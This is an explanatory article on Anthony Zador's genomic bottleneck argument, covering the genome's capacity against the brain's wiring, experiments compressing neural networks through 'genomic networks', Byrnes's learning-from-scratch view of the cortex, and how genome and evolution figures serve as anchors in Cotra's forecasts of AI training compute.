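# Zador's genomic bottleneck argument and its use in AI forecasting

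## Zador's 2019 argument and the size of the genome

The genomic bottleneck is the gap between the information a genome can hold and the much larger amount needed to list every connection in a large brain. Biologists had long known of this gap, but Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, named it and drew a lesson from it for artificial intelligence. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour is innate, not learned from the animal's own experience, and that evolution has to encode the wiring behind it in a very small genome.

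AI forecasters have since used this reasoning because it bears on how much of human ability evolution supplied in advance, and so on how much data or computation a machine would need to match it. The genome's small size can be interpreted in two opposite ways. One is that the genome carries the compressed product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so a newborn brain starts far ahead of an untrained machine. The other is that less than a gigabyte cannot hold much knowledge, so the brain must learn nearly everything it knows.

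### Two meanings of "learning"

An artificial neural network is a program built from simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. People often compare weights to the strengths of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If every unit connects to every other, a network of N units has about N² weights and one threshold per unit, or about N² + N parameters. A network of a thousand units therefore has about a million parameters.

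In machine learning, "learning" means extracting statistical regularities from data and storing them in a model's parameters. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a lasting change in behaviour caused by an individual's experience. They would not say that a retina learns when it wires itself up from genetic instructions.

Most of AI's successes in the 2010s relied on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, such as a picture paired with the word "giraffe". Supervised learning needs a great many examples. Zador cited one system that trained on more than ten million pairs of questions and answers. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers.

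Children do not learn this way, and several leading researchers concluded that children must rely on unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in data without labels. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared intelligence to a cake: unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning, which works from rewards, the cherry. If he was right, children have an algorithm that nobody has discovered, and finding it is the main task for AI. Zador was responding to this view, which he also attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

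LeCun accepted that a learner needs some built-in structure. His best-known invention, the convolutional network, has a built-in assumption, or prior, that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. But in a Stanford debate reported by See (2018) in *deep learning structure and innate priors*, he called built-in structure a "necessary evil" and expected better unsupervised learning to make much of it obsolete. The disagreement continued after Zador's paper. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, again held that humans and animals seem to pick up massive amounts of background knowledge largely by observation. In January 2026 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that "we learn everything", as quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026).

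### The argument in steps

Zador's reply comes down to five claims:

1. Many animals function too soon after birth to have learned what they do.
2. Natural selection favours competence at birth.
3. The genome of an animal with a large brain cannot list that brain's connections one by one.
4. The genome must therefore encode compact rules for wiring the brain, and these rules give rise to innate behaviour.
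5. The limit may be useful, because rules short enough to fit are likely to be general ones that also work in new situations.

The behavioural evidence is mostly about how soon after birth animals become capable. A colt walks within hours, and spiders can hunt from the start. By Zador's estimate, many animals function well after a million seconds of life (about twelve days), a hundred thousand (about one day), or fewer. He granted that no known principle rules out an unsupervised algorithm far better than existing ones, but he doubted that even a very clever one could learn these behaviours that quickly. Some of his examples are weaker. A squirrel that jumps from tree to tree within months of birth, for instance, has had several million seconds to practise.

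Early competence alone does not show that a skill is genetic, since the young might copy their parents. Zador's example of burrowing mice meets this objection. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and a second tunnel for escape, while its sister species, the deer mouse, digs one short tunnel to a nest. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, swapped pups between the species and found no effect on their burrows. Among deer mice that had reached the digging age of 27 days, 4 of 14 fostered animals and 5 of 20 raised by their own parents dug complete burrows. Among oldfield mice, 8 of 16 raised by deer mice dug escape tunnels, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own species. These groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of fostering, but crosses between the species also suggest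 that the difference is genetic. Ten of 11 young hybrids dug complete burrows, as oldfield mice of that age usually do, while none of 16 deer mice did.

Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) report in *Behavioral genetics and genomics* that laboratory-born mice dig the burrow typical of their species even if they have never encountered soil or watched another mouse dig. They also report that island and mainland deer mice differ greatly in aggression in the wild, but that this difference showed no heritable component when researchers raised the offspring of wild mice in the same laboratory. A consistent difference between two populations is therefore weak evidence of innateness unless researchers have controlled for upbringing.

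To show why selection would favour innate skill, Zador imagined two species that reach the same level as adults. One performs at 98 per cent of that level at birth. The other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. Other things being equal, the first wins, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up that Zador co-wrote, turned the idea into a formula. Let p(t) be the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) the share of its responses that are correct, and k a number between 0 and 1 for how much the skill matters to survival. Then:

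p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − k(1 − c(t))]

If k is 0.1, an animal that responds correctly 98 per cent of the time has a 0.998 probability of surviving each step, and one that responds correctly half the time has a 0.95 probability. If neither kind improves, about 98 per cent of the first and 60 per cent of the second are alive after ten steps.

An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are. Learning has an advantage over innate behavior when the surroundings change within a lifetime, or when it eventually leads to better performance. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long, which is an awkward gap because people want to apply the argument to humans.

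### The capacity calculation

DNA is a chain of bases, and each base is one of four kinds, so it can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases:

3 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

Zador rounds this up to about one gigabyte, an hour or so of streaming video.

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. A complete list of the wiring has to name, for every synapse, the neuron on the receiving end. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits:

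10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

The second figure is about 620,000 times the first, or 10 to the power 5.8. Zador described the gap in the 2019 paper as "at least six" orders of magnitude, which is slightly too strong for these figures. However, he used a low count of synapses and left out the bits needed to record the strength of each connection. Correcting either would widen the gap.

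Published versions of the ratio differ because researchers round differently and do not all count the same tissue. Shuvaev and colleagues give five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Alexei Koulakov, Zador's collaborator, also counts only the cortex in his slides *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*. He multiplies 10¹⁰ neurons by 10⁴ synapses each and compares the resulting 400 terabytes with one gigabyte for the genome. Leaving out the order of each neuron's thousand targets, which carries no information, would shorten the list of connections by between eight and nine bits per synapse, but the list would still be more than 400,000 times too long for the genome.

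The genome of a small enough animal has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of neurons would take 302², or 91,204, bits. The worm's genome of about 10⁸ base pairs can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, about 2,000 times as many. Worms of one inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, so their genome could work as a lookup table.

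A large brain has to grow by rules. The single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Other rules guide growing nerve fibres to their destinations using molecular tags on cell surfaces, or repeat one small circuit many times. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), a paper from Zador's laboratory, argues that the mismatch between the size of the genome and the complexity of the brain's wiring requires some form of compression, so brain development must follow orderly rules.

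Zador's suggestion that the limit is useful draws on an idea from statistics. A model with too many adjustable numbers can fit its data perfectly and still predict badly. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a straight line predicts 10, but a curve with five free coefficients can pass through all four points and predict 42. Statisticians guard against this with a regulariser, a constraint that favours simple models. A small genome might act as a regulariser for brains by favouring wiring rules general enough to suit many tasks. In support, Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. He also points to the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times larger than the human one, as a sign that the human genome could have been larger and that its limited capacity might be "a feature rather than a bug".

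The lungfish is weak evidence for this. Even a human genome 40 times longer would be too short to hold the full list by a factor of about 15,000, so the bottleneck would remain. A genome's length also sets only an upper limit on how much it encodes. Whether compression favours rules that generalise has to be tested by experiment, and Shuvaev and colleagues later did so in artificial networks.

### Evolution as an outer loop

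Zador describes animal intelligence as the product of two nested processes. The outer loop is evolution, in which genomes vary, each genome builds a brain, and the number of offspring an animal leaves determines how much of its genome is passed on. The inner loop is learning, in which experience adjusts an individual's synapses during its life. The genome is the only link between the two. An animal's synapse strengths are not passed to its offspring, and selection can change the wiring of its descendants only by changing the genetic rules that build it.

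An artificial network usually starts from random weights and inherits nothing from evolution, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning. Zador therefore proposed that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or as inaccurate, a name as "supervised learning". This is a fair objection to the usual comparison between a child's handful of examples and a machine's millions, which counts all of the machine's data but leaves out what shaped the child's ancestors.

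The new name does not specify how large the ancestral contribution was. Zador refers to the life experiences of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, but whatever the genome retained of that experience had to fit into 750 megabytes, alongside the instructions for every other organ. The amount of experience that went into the outer loop and the amount of information that came out are separate quantities, and one can be large without the other.

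### What a small genome does not prove

The capacity calculation gives the number of bits needed to list an arbitrary wiring diagram, one with no pattern. Adult wiring must therefore be regular enough for short rules to produce it, or something besides the genome must fill in the detail, or both. That other source could be learning or chance. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) stresses that random variation in gene activity and development, together with the environment, makes brains differ in ways that nobody could predict from the genome alone.

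If the adult brain held 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits of detail with no pattern, the genome could account for about one part in 600,000 of it, and experience and chance would have to supply the rest. But a short genome could specify nearly all of the brain's wiring if that wiring is highly regular. The genome is the same size in both cases, so its size cannot show which is true. In *Critique of Pure Learning*, a set of talk slides, Zador favors regularity and puts the real complexity of the wiring at birth far below its apparent complexity, a claim that needs evidence from brains.

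One of Zador's own examples shows that a network with a compact specification can still require a lot of learning. The 2019 paper's list of short rules that can specify a network includes this one: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. The rule is brief, but producing the intricate network it specifies takes a vast amount of practice. A genome might likewise hold a compact learning rule and a few goals, and leave the content to experience. LeCun could therefore accept the entire capacity calculation without giving up his view.

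The case for innateness therefore rests on behaviour. It is strongest for insects, spiders and other short-lived animals, whose behaviour is mostly innate, and for particular responses in mammals, such as a mouse's defensive reaction to a looming shape overhead. In other cases, animals often inherit a scaffold for learning. Young rats form a mental map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, using brain cells that each become active in a particular place, but they have to learn a new map in every new environment. The burrowing mice also suggest that a striking innate difference may need few genetic changes. Both species dig with the same rhythmic movements, and Metz and colleagues say the genetic variants they traced may act on the drive to dig.

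The argument is hardest to apply to humans. Zador himself calls them an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal, and on language he says only that innate circuits may provide a scaffold. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the innate share of abilities such as language is hotly debated, while the importance of innate factors in other animals is less so. In his slides, Zador credits human success mainly to culture, which he describes as breaking the genomic bottleneck because people pass on knowledge through speech and writing without fitting it into DNA. If he is right, the large head start a spider gets from its genome is weak evidence that humans get an equally large one in mathematics or programming.

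## What a small genome can pass on

The size of the genome limits how much it can pass on, but does not show what it passes on. Its 750 megabytes could hold compressed wiring, which would let parts of a newborn brain work straight away, like a trained network. They could instead hold a learning system and the signals that train it. Most of the brain would then start out ignorant, like an untrained network with a well-designed training programme.

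### Compressing a network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea of compressed wiring in artificial networks. They used a large network to represent the brain and a much smaller "genomic network" to represent the genome. The genomic network takes the binary labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Each digit in a label represents whether the cell has a particular molecular tag. Running the genomic network on every pair of neurons produces all the weights of the large network.

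Their simplest task was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, which made 636,010 parameters. Every neuron had a ten-digit label. A pixel's label gave its position in the image, in a code that changes by one digit between neighbours, so the genomic network could easily assign related weights to nearby pixels. The training went as follows:

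1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the genomic network to predict the resulting weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones the genomic network generates.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The researchers then tested the large network on new images, using only the generated weights. They describe the goal as minimising

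J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where G is the genomic network, E₀ the error of the large network before any further training, H the amount of information in G, and λ the weight given to keeping G small. In practice they fixed the size of G and reduced the error as far as they could.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Before further training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
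| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | near full score | |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | near final level | |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on either set of images. The 94 per cent result on MNIST came from genomic networks with a total of 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits each, these take up less than 8 kilobytes, or about one part in 95,000 of the human genome's capacity. The large network had processed five million images, counting repeats. A very small code can therefore hold a working skill derived from a great deal of experience, so a small genome does not prove that evolution passes on little competence.

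The compression ratios are less impressive than they look, because the large networks had more capacity than they needed. Shuvaev and colleagues note that ordinary pruning can remove 90 per cent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. In BeamRider, training only about doubled the score, so there was less skill to preserve than in the image tasks.

### Starting ahead and learning faster

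A newborn with useful wiring might start at a higher level, learn faster, or both. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher accuracy but didn't learn faster. When the researchers aligned the learning curves at the same accuracy, compressed and ordinary networks improved at the same rate.

If a bottleneck favours general rules, as Zador suggests, compressed wiring should also help with new tasks. But networks that started with compressed weights learned from MNIST's handwritten digits took somewhat longer to learn to recognise clothing, in the Fashion-MNIST dataset, than networks that started from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that both tasks are too simple to require general features of images.

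They had more success going from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Transferring all nine layers through the genomic networks worked as well as copying the trained weights directly, with 92 times fewer parameters. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers tend to respond to simple features that many images share, and later ones to the categories of a particular task, so compression helped only when the transferred layers held features general enough to reuse.

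In HalfCheetah, a network controls the joints of a simulated animal and earns reward for running forward. Ordinary networks often found odd solutions, such as tumbling or sliding on the animal's back, while the compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than networks that started with the uncompressed weights. These results are the best evidence that compression acts as a regulariser, but they come from a very small network compressed less than fivefold.

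### How far the experiments reach

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* puts the brain's compression at about 400,000-fold and quotes Koulakov as saying that technology cannot yet match it. That is more than 100 times the best ratio in the video games and over 4,000 times the 92-fold compression on CIFAR-10. Larger networks might allow greater compression, because the shortest label that can identify each neuron grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Going from a thousand neurons to a million doubles the label from 10 binary digits to 20, while the number of possible connections rises a millionfold. But this calculation gives only the size of the smallest genomic network that can tell every neuron apart, and does not show that such a network could produce wiring that works.

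The method also has two advantages that natural selection lacks. After each round of training, the genomic network learns directly from the large network's new weights, as if parents could write what they had learned into their children's DNA. It also uses gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Shuvaev and colleagues call the feedback from trained weights Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution, because selection for learning a behaviour quickly can gradually make it innate. Their results show that short codes for competent networks exist, but not how easily evolution could find them.

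In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, an independent group, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), applied the same idea to a different kind of network. They built networks from copies of one module and gave them two memory tasks, one of which was to report whether the latest digit in a sequence matched one from several steps earlier. A small genomic network generated only the connections between modules. The number of parameters needed to train those connections directly grows with the length of memory and with the square of the module's size, but the genomic network stayed almost the same size as the memory grew longer.

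The generated connections were also more regular. Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct 90 per cent of the connections across 30 modules, compared with more than 25 when the connections were trained directly. In networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also held up better when Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to them. These results support the claim that a bottleneck leads to simpler, sturdier wiring. They do not replicate the innate skill or the transfer to new tasks, because the output connections still needed training and the researchers left generalisation to later work. The method also relied on gradients, and some of the genomic networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

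### Regularity in real brains

A brain's wiring can be compressed only if it is regular enough, and the fruit fly's is, to a considerable degree. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) sorts 131,811 neurons into 8,453 types. A table of which types connect to which has about 240 times fewer entries than a table of individual neurons. The paper also describes a successful model of much of the fly's visual system that was built on these cell types and had only 734 free parameters.

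*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2024) searched the wiring of several small animals for repeated patterns and found many, including small circuits that recur more often than expected by chance. It found no significant evidence of such circuits in the head of the worm *C. elegans*, though feedback connections were still common there. This result might be expected in an animal whose genome has room to list every connection, but patterns are also harder to detect in a small network.

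There is also a plausible biological mechanism by which a small genome could specify a large brain. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) estimates that listing the mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, but argues that the genome has to supply less than this. Dividing cells form a family tree whose branches differ in gene activity. These differences form gradients across the growing tissue, which nerve fibres can follow over long distances.

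These findings make it credible that a genome can encode the brain's wiring in compressed form, but they cover only which kinds of cells connect. Two brains could have the same connections between cell types and still differ in the strengths of individual synapses, which may store much of what an animal learns.

### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, takes the other view of most of the brain. He argues that three regions are useless to the animal until they have learned something: the cortex; the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions; and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Together they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. In *Two subsystems*, the next post in his series, he calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, which works from birth,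 is the Steering Subsystem. It is mainly the hypothalamus, which regulates drives such as hunger, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord.

Byrnes accepts that the genome specifies the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each area learns, so he is not claiming that the cortex is a blank slate. He also allows that learned circuits can produce innate behaviour. For example, a bird's genome might enable it to recognise a good song but not to sing one, and the bird would then learn to sing it by trial and error.

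Some of his evidence comes from newborns. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Innate skill can exist outside the cortex. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *How brain calculates quick escape* attributes mice's escape from a looming shape to a link between two brainstem structures. When researchers cut that link, the mice froze instead of fleeing.

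Another argument is that a general learning algorithm with different inputs would explain why different parts of the cortex look much alike but end up doing very different jobs, such as vision and language. Byrnes admits that opinions differ on how uniform the cortex is.

He also uses the genomic bottleneck as evidence for learning. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, and he finds it hard to believe that a genome of less than a gigabyte fixes the exact connections of each. If those connections are partly random, the circuits that receive the granule cells' signals can use them only by learning. The genome's size alone cannot show that the connections are random. Fruit flies provide better evidence, because genetically identical flies have different connections in a comparable group of cells.

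A reader who replied to Byrnes raised the most direct counter-evidence. In animals whose eyelids researchers had kept shut from birth, neurons in the visual cortex still responded selectively to lines at particular angles. Orderly maps of the senses also appear across the cortex in species that diverged tens of millions of years ago. Byrnes allows that learning can begin before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina that serve as practice data. That may be right, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because he can attribute almost any early cortical skill to unobserved practice.

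### Reward functions and the spider

If the cortex starts out ignorant, something has to direct what it learns. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that the brain trains itself with many cost functions, or measures of error, which differ between regions and change as the animal develops. Adam Marblestone, who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, has since combined this idea with Byrnes's. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he suggested that evolution put much of its complexity into reward and loss functions. He compared these functions to computer code that sets a curriculum for each part of the brain, and such code could be short enough to fit in a small genome.

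The difficulty is that many human fears and desires concern things the genome cannot describe in advance. A child's concept of a spider forms in the cortex through experience, and the genome has no way of specifying which neurons will end up representing it. Byrnes's solution, as Marblestone explains it, works like this:

1. A simple visual system in the brainstem detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. An innate circuit triggers a flinch.
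2. Another group of neurons, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch shortly before it happens.
3. Inputs that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade. If activity in the cortex's "spider" neurons tends to come before a flinch, those neurons gain influence over the Thought Assessor.
4. From then on, the word "spider" or a warning that one is on your back can set off some of the innate reaction, although the brainstem has detected nothing.

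The genome needs to supply only the crude detector, the flinch and a rule for learning to predict when the flinch will occur. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, adds that the learned reaction is usually weaker than the original, as when expecting a spider is less unpleasant than seeing one jump out. Marblestone thinks shame, a reaction far older than science, could become attached in the same way to a mistake made in front of an admired scientist.

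Atlases of cell types in the mouse brain fit this division of labour. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) points out that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a modest set of types many times. The paper compares the deep regions to software full of special rules, and the cortex to a model that improves by getting larger. Researchers can produce thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of neurons in these deep regions.

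These atlases show where the genome specifies many different parts, but not what the parts compute. The brainstem's many cell types could serve reflexes, bodily regulation or reward signals, and compressed wiring for innate behaviour would produce much the same pattern. Marblestone told Patel that he did not know how much of the genome goes into each system. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring their framework and helping with the writing, so their interpretation is not an independent check on his.

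Evidence about training signals comes from other animals. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone describes dopamine neurons in songbirds that signal whether a note came closer to the song the bird is trying to copy. The signal changes when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising alone. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Brains therefore do use several specialised training signals. It is much less certain whether they use hundreds of Thought Assessors to connect instincts to abstract concepts, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

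### Where the accounts are compatible

Both accounts can be true of different parts of the same brain. The mouse's escape circuit and the spider's hunting skill need connections that work without being learned, and compressed wiring explains how a genome could supply them. Byrnes's account also needs such circuits, because its reward signals depend on innate detectors and reflexes. Byrnes objects that Zador, in the 2019 paper, treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ radically from the brainstem. But Zador also sees innate circuits as a scaffold for learning.

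The disagreement is over the cortex. Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it implies that the cortex inherits something like trained weights. If he is right, evolution contributes only goals, learning rules and a layout to human thought, and every concept has to come from experience. If compressed wiring extends into the cortex, a newborn may also inherit some content, such as a readiness to detect edges. The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues show that a short code can hold useful weights, but not that the human genome holds such a code for the cortex. Evidence from animals without visual experience suggests that parts of the sensory cortex have useful structure very early, but it doesn't similarly suggest that anyone inherits abstract knowledge.

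## Evolution and genome size in forecasts of training compute

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to use evolution and the genome as yardsticks for AI. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was around 2050. She measured the computation needed for training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, mention a survey in which her draft was the second most cited basis for people's AI timelines, after respondents' own reasoning.

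Cotra's report does not cite Zador where it sets out these yardsticks, but its reasoning is similar to his. Cotra thought that natural selection had optimised the human ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. Scott Alexander came closer to Zador's argument in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a passage that also does not mention Zador, he wrote that humans "aren't blank slates", so their training data includes everything their ancestors observed during evolution.

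### From an anchor to a date

Cotra split her question in two: how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms, and when anyone could pay for it. Because nobody could measure the compute requirement directly, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much compute was needed to produce it. She called these quantities biological anchors.

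Three of her six anchors start from the brain's computing speed, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed a machine would need ten times that, estimated that an ordinary neural network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and extrapolated from existing systems how much data it would need. The three anchors differ only in horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The horizon might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company.

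| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed, feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
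| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent went to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

Cotra used three trends to turn a compute requirement into a date. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

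The genome anchor puts the training requirement at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which would have cost $30 quadrillion in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every three years, the requirement falls about 160-fold by 2042. If a dollar also buys about 450 times as much compute by then, training would cost roughly $400 billion, about what the spending trend reaches that year.

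Cotra expected each trend to level off eventually, so the compute required by the evolution anchor would remain unaffordable throughout the century. Even in 2100, 1 per cent of an American economy that had grown by 3 per cent a year would buy only about a fifth of it. Cotra used a wide range of values for each anchor, not just the median, and combined the results using a weight for each anchor. Astral Codex Ten reports that this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

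### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation that one human brain does while growing up, which Cotra took to last about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Zador's argument counts against using this figure unadjusted, because the figure leaves out everything that evolution contributed before birth. Cotra recognised that babies may be born with "baked-in priors" about faces, language or the behaviour of objects, and that a machine might need extra training to catch up. Existing systems also needed far more data than a person takes in. For these and other reasons she raised the median a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. She then argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. She therefore gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford,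 which raised the median again, to 10²⁸.

Later events supported her on the unadjusted figure. PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022, was not transformative, even though training it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the computation of a human upbringing.

Zador's argument does not settle how much compute to add for evolution. If a newborn inherits mainly a learning algorithm and a set of reward signals, engineers would be limited by knowledge rather than compute, because they might train a machine with close to 10²⁴ FLOP once they found an equally good algorithm.

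### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra dated these to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Since most animals over that period were tiny, she modelled the average one as a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system might perform 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed that 10²¹ were alive at any time:

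10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Treating every animal as a worm distorts the total less than it might seem. Seven billion humans perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and humans did not exist for nearly all of evolutionary history. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, mistakenly gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

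The size of the genome does not show whether 10⁴¹ is too high, because the amount of information a search finds does not determine how long the search takes. The combination to a lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, contains about ten bits of information. Trying every combination can take a thousand attempts, but a person who can feel each dial click into place needs at most thirty. Natural selection gets little feedback of this kind, since an animal's survival is a single noisy signal about its whole genome, whereas modern training methods calculate a separate correction for every parameter. Zador allows that artificial evolution might be much faster than natural evolution.

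Some evidence suggests that Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on the computation done by evolution, is too high. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP in training, which on Cotra's figures equals a hundredth of a second of evolution. Cotra reasoned that if machines needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She also thought that engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness. She still kept the estimate at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation she had left out.

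### Criticisms of the evolution anchor

The forecaster Nuño Sempere and another reviewer, Jennifer Lin, objected that Cotra had counted the computation done by evolving brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt, who collected the criticisms of this anchor, list Sempere's addition as between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would be negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹, but his upper figure is only a minimum.

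Defenders of the anchor reply that if the animals' brains use 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the simulation could use another 4 × 10²⁴ for their surroundings without changing the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10¹² FLOP per second for each ten-metre square, about the output of a good graphics card. This may be enough to simulate a world of large animals. However, it leaves only about 4,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings, and using a graphics card's output for each worm would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude. The reply works only if a coarsely simulated world could produce intelligence, and nobody knows whether it could.

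Other critics tried to estimate the computation for the whole planet. One blogger estimated that simulating the Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The researcher Ege Erdil used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy that physics allows a computation to use, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that natural processes were far less efficient than that, so they used the efficiency of the human body and got an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's own figure. As they point out, the computation that evolution used is different from the computation that people would need to reproduce its result, and the critics do not always separate the two.

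Erdil also raised a selection effect. Observers can exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. If most planets with animals never produce intelligence, Earth was unusually lucky, and a typical rerun of evolution would take far more computation to produce it. Ahuja and Schmidt put this correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would move the anchor to 10⁴⁷. The correction matters to anyone who uses the evolution anchor as an upper bound, but it hardly changes Cotra's dates, because the anchor had a weight of only 10 per cent and its median was already unaffordable before 2100.

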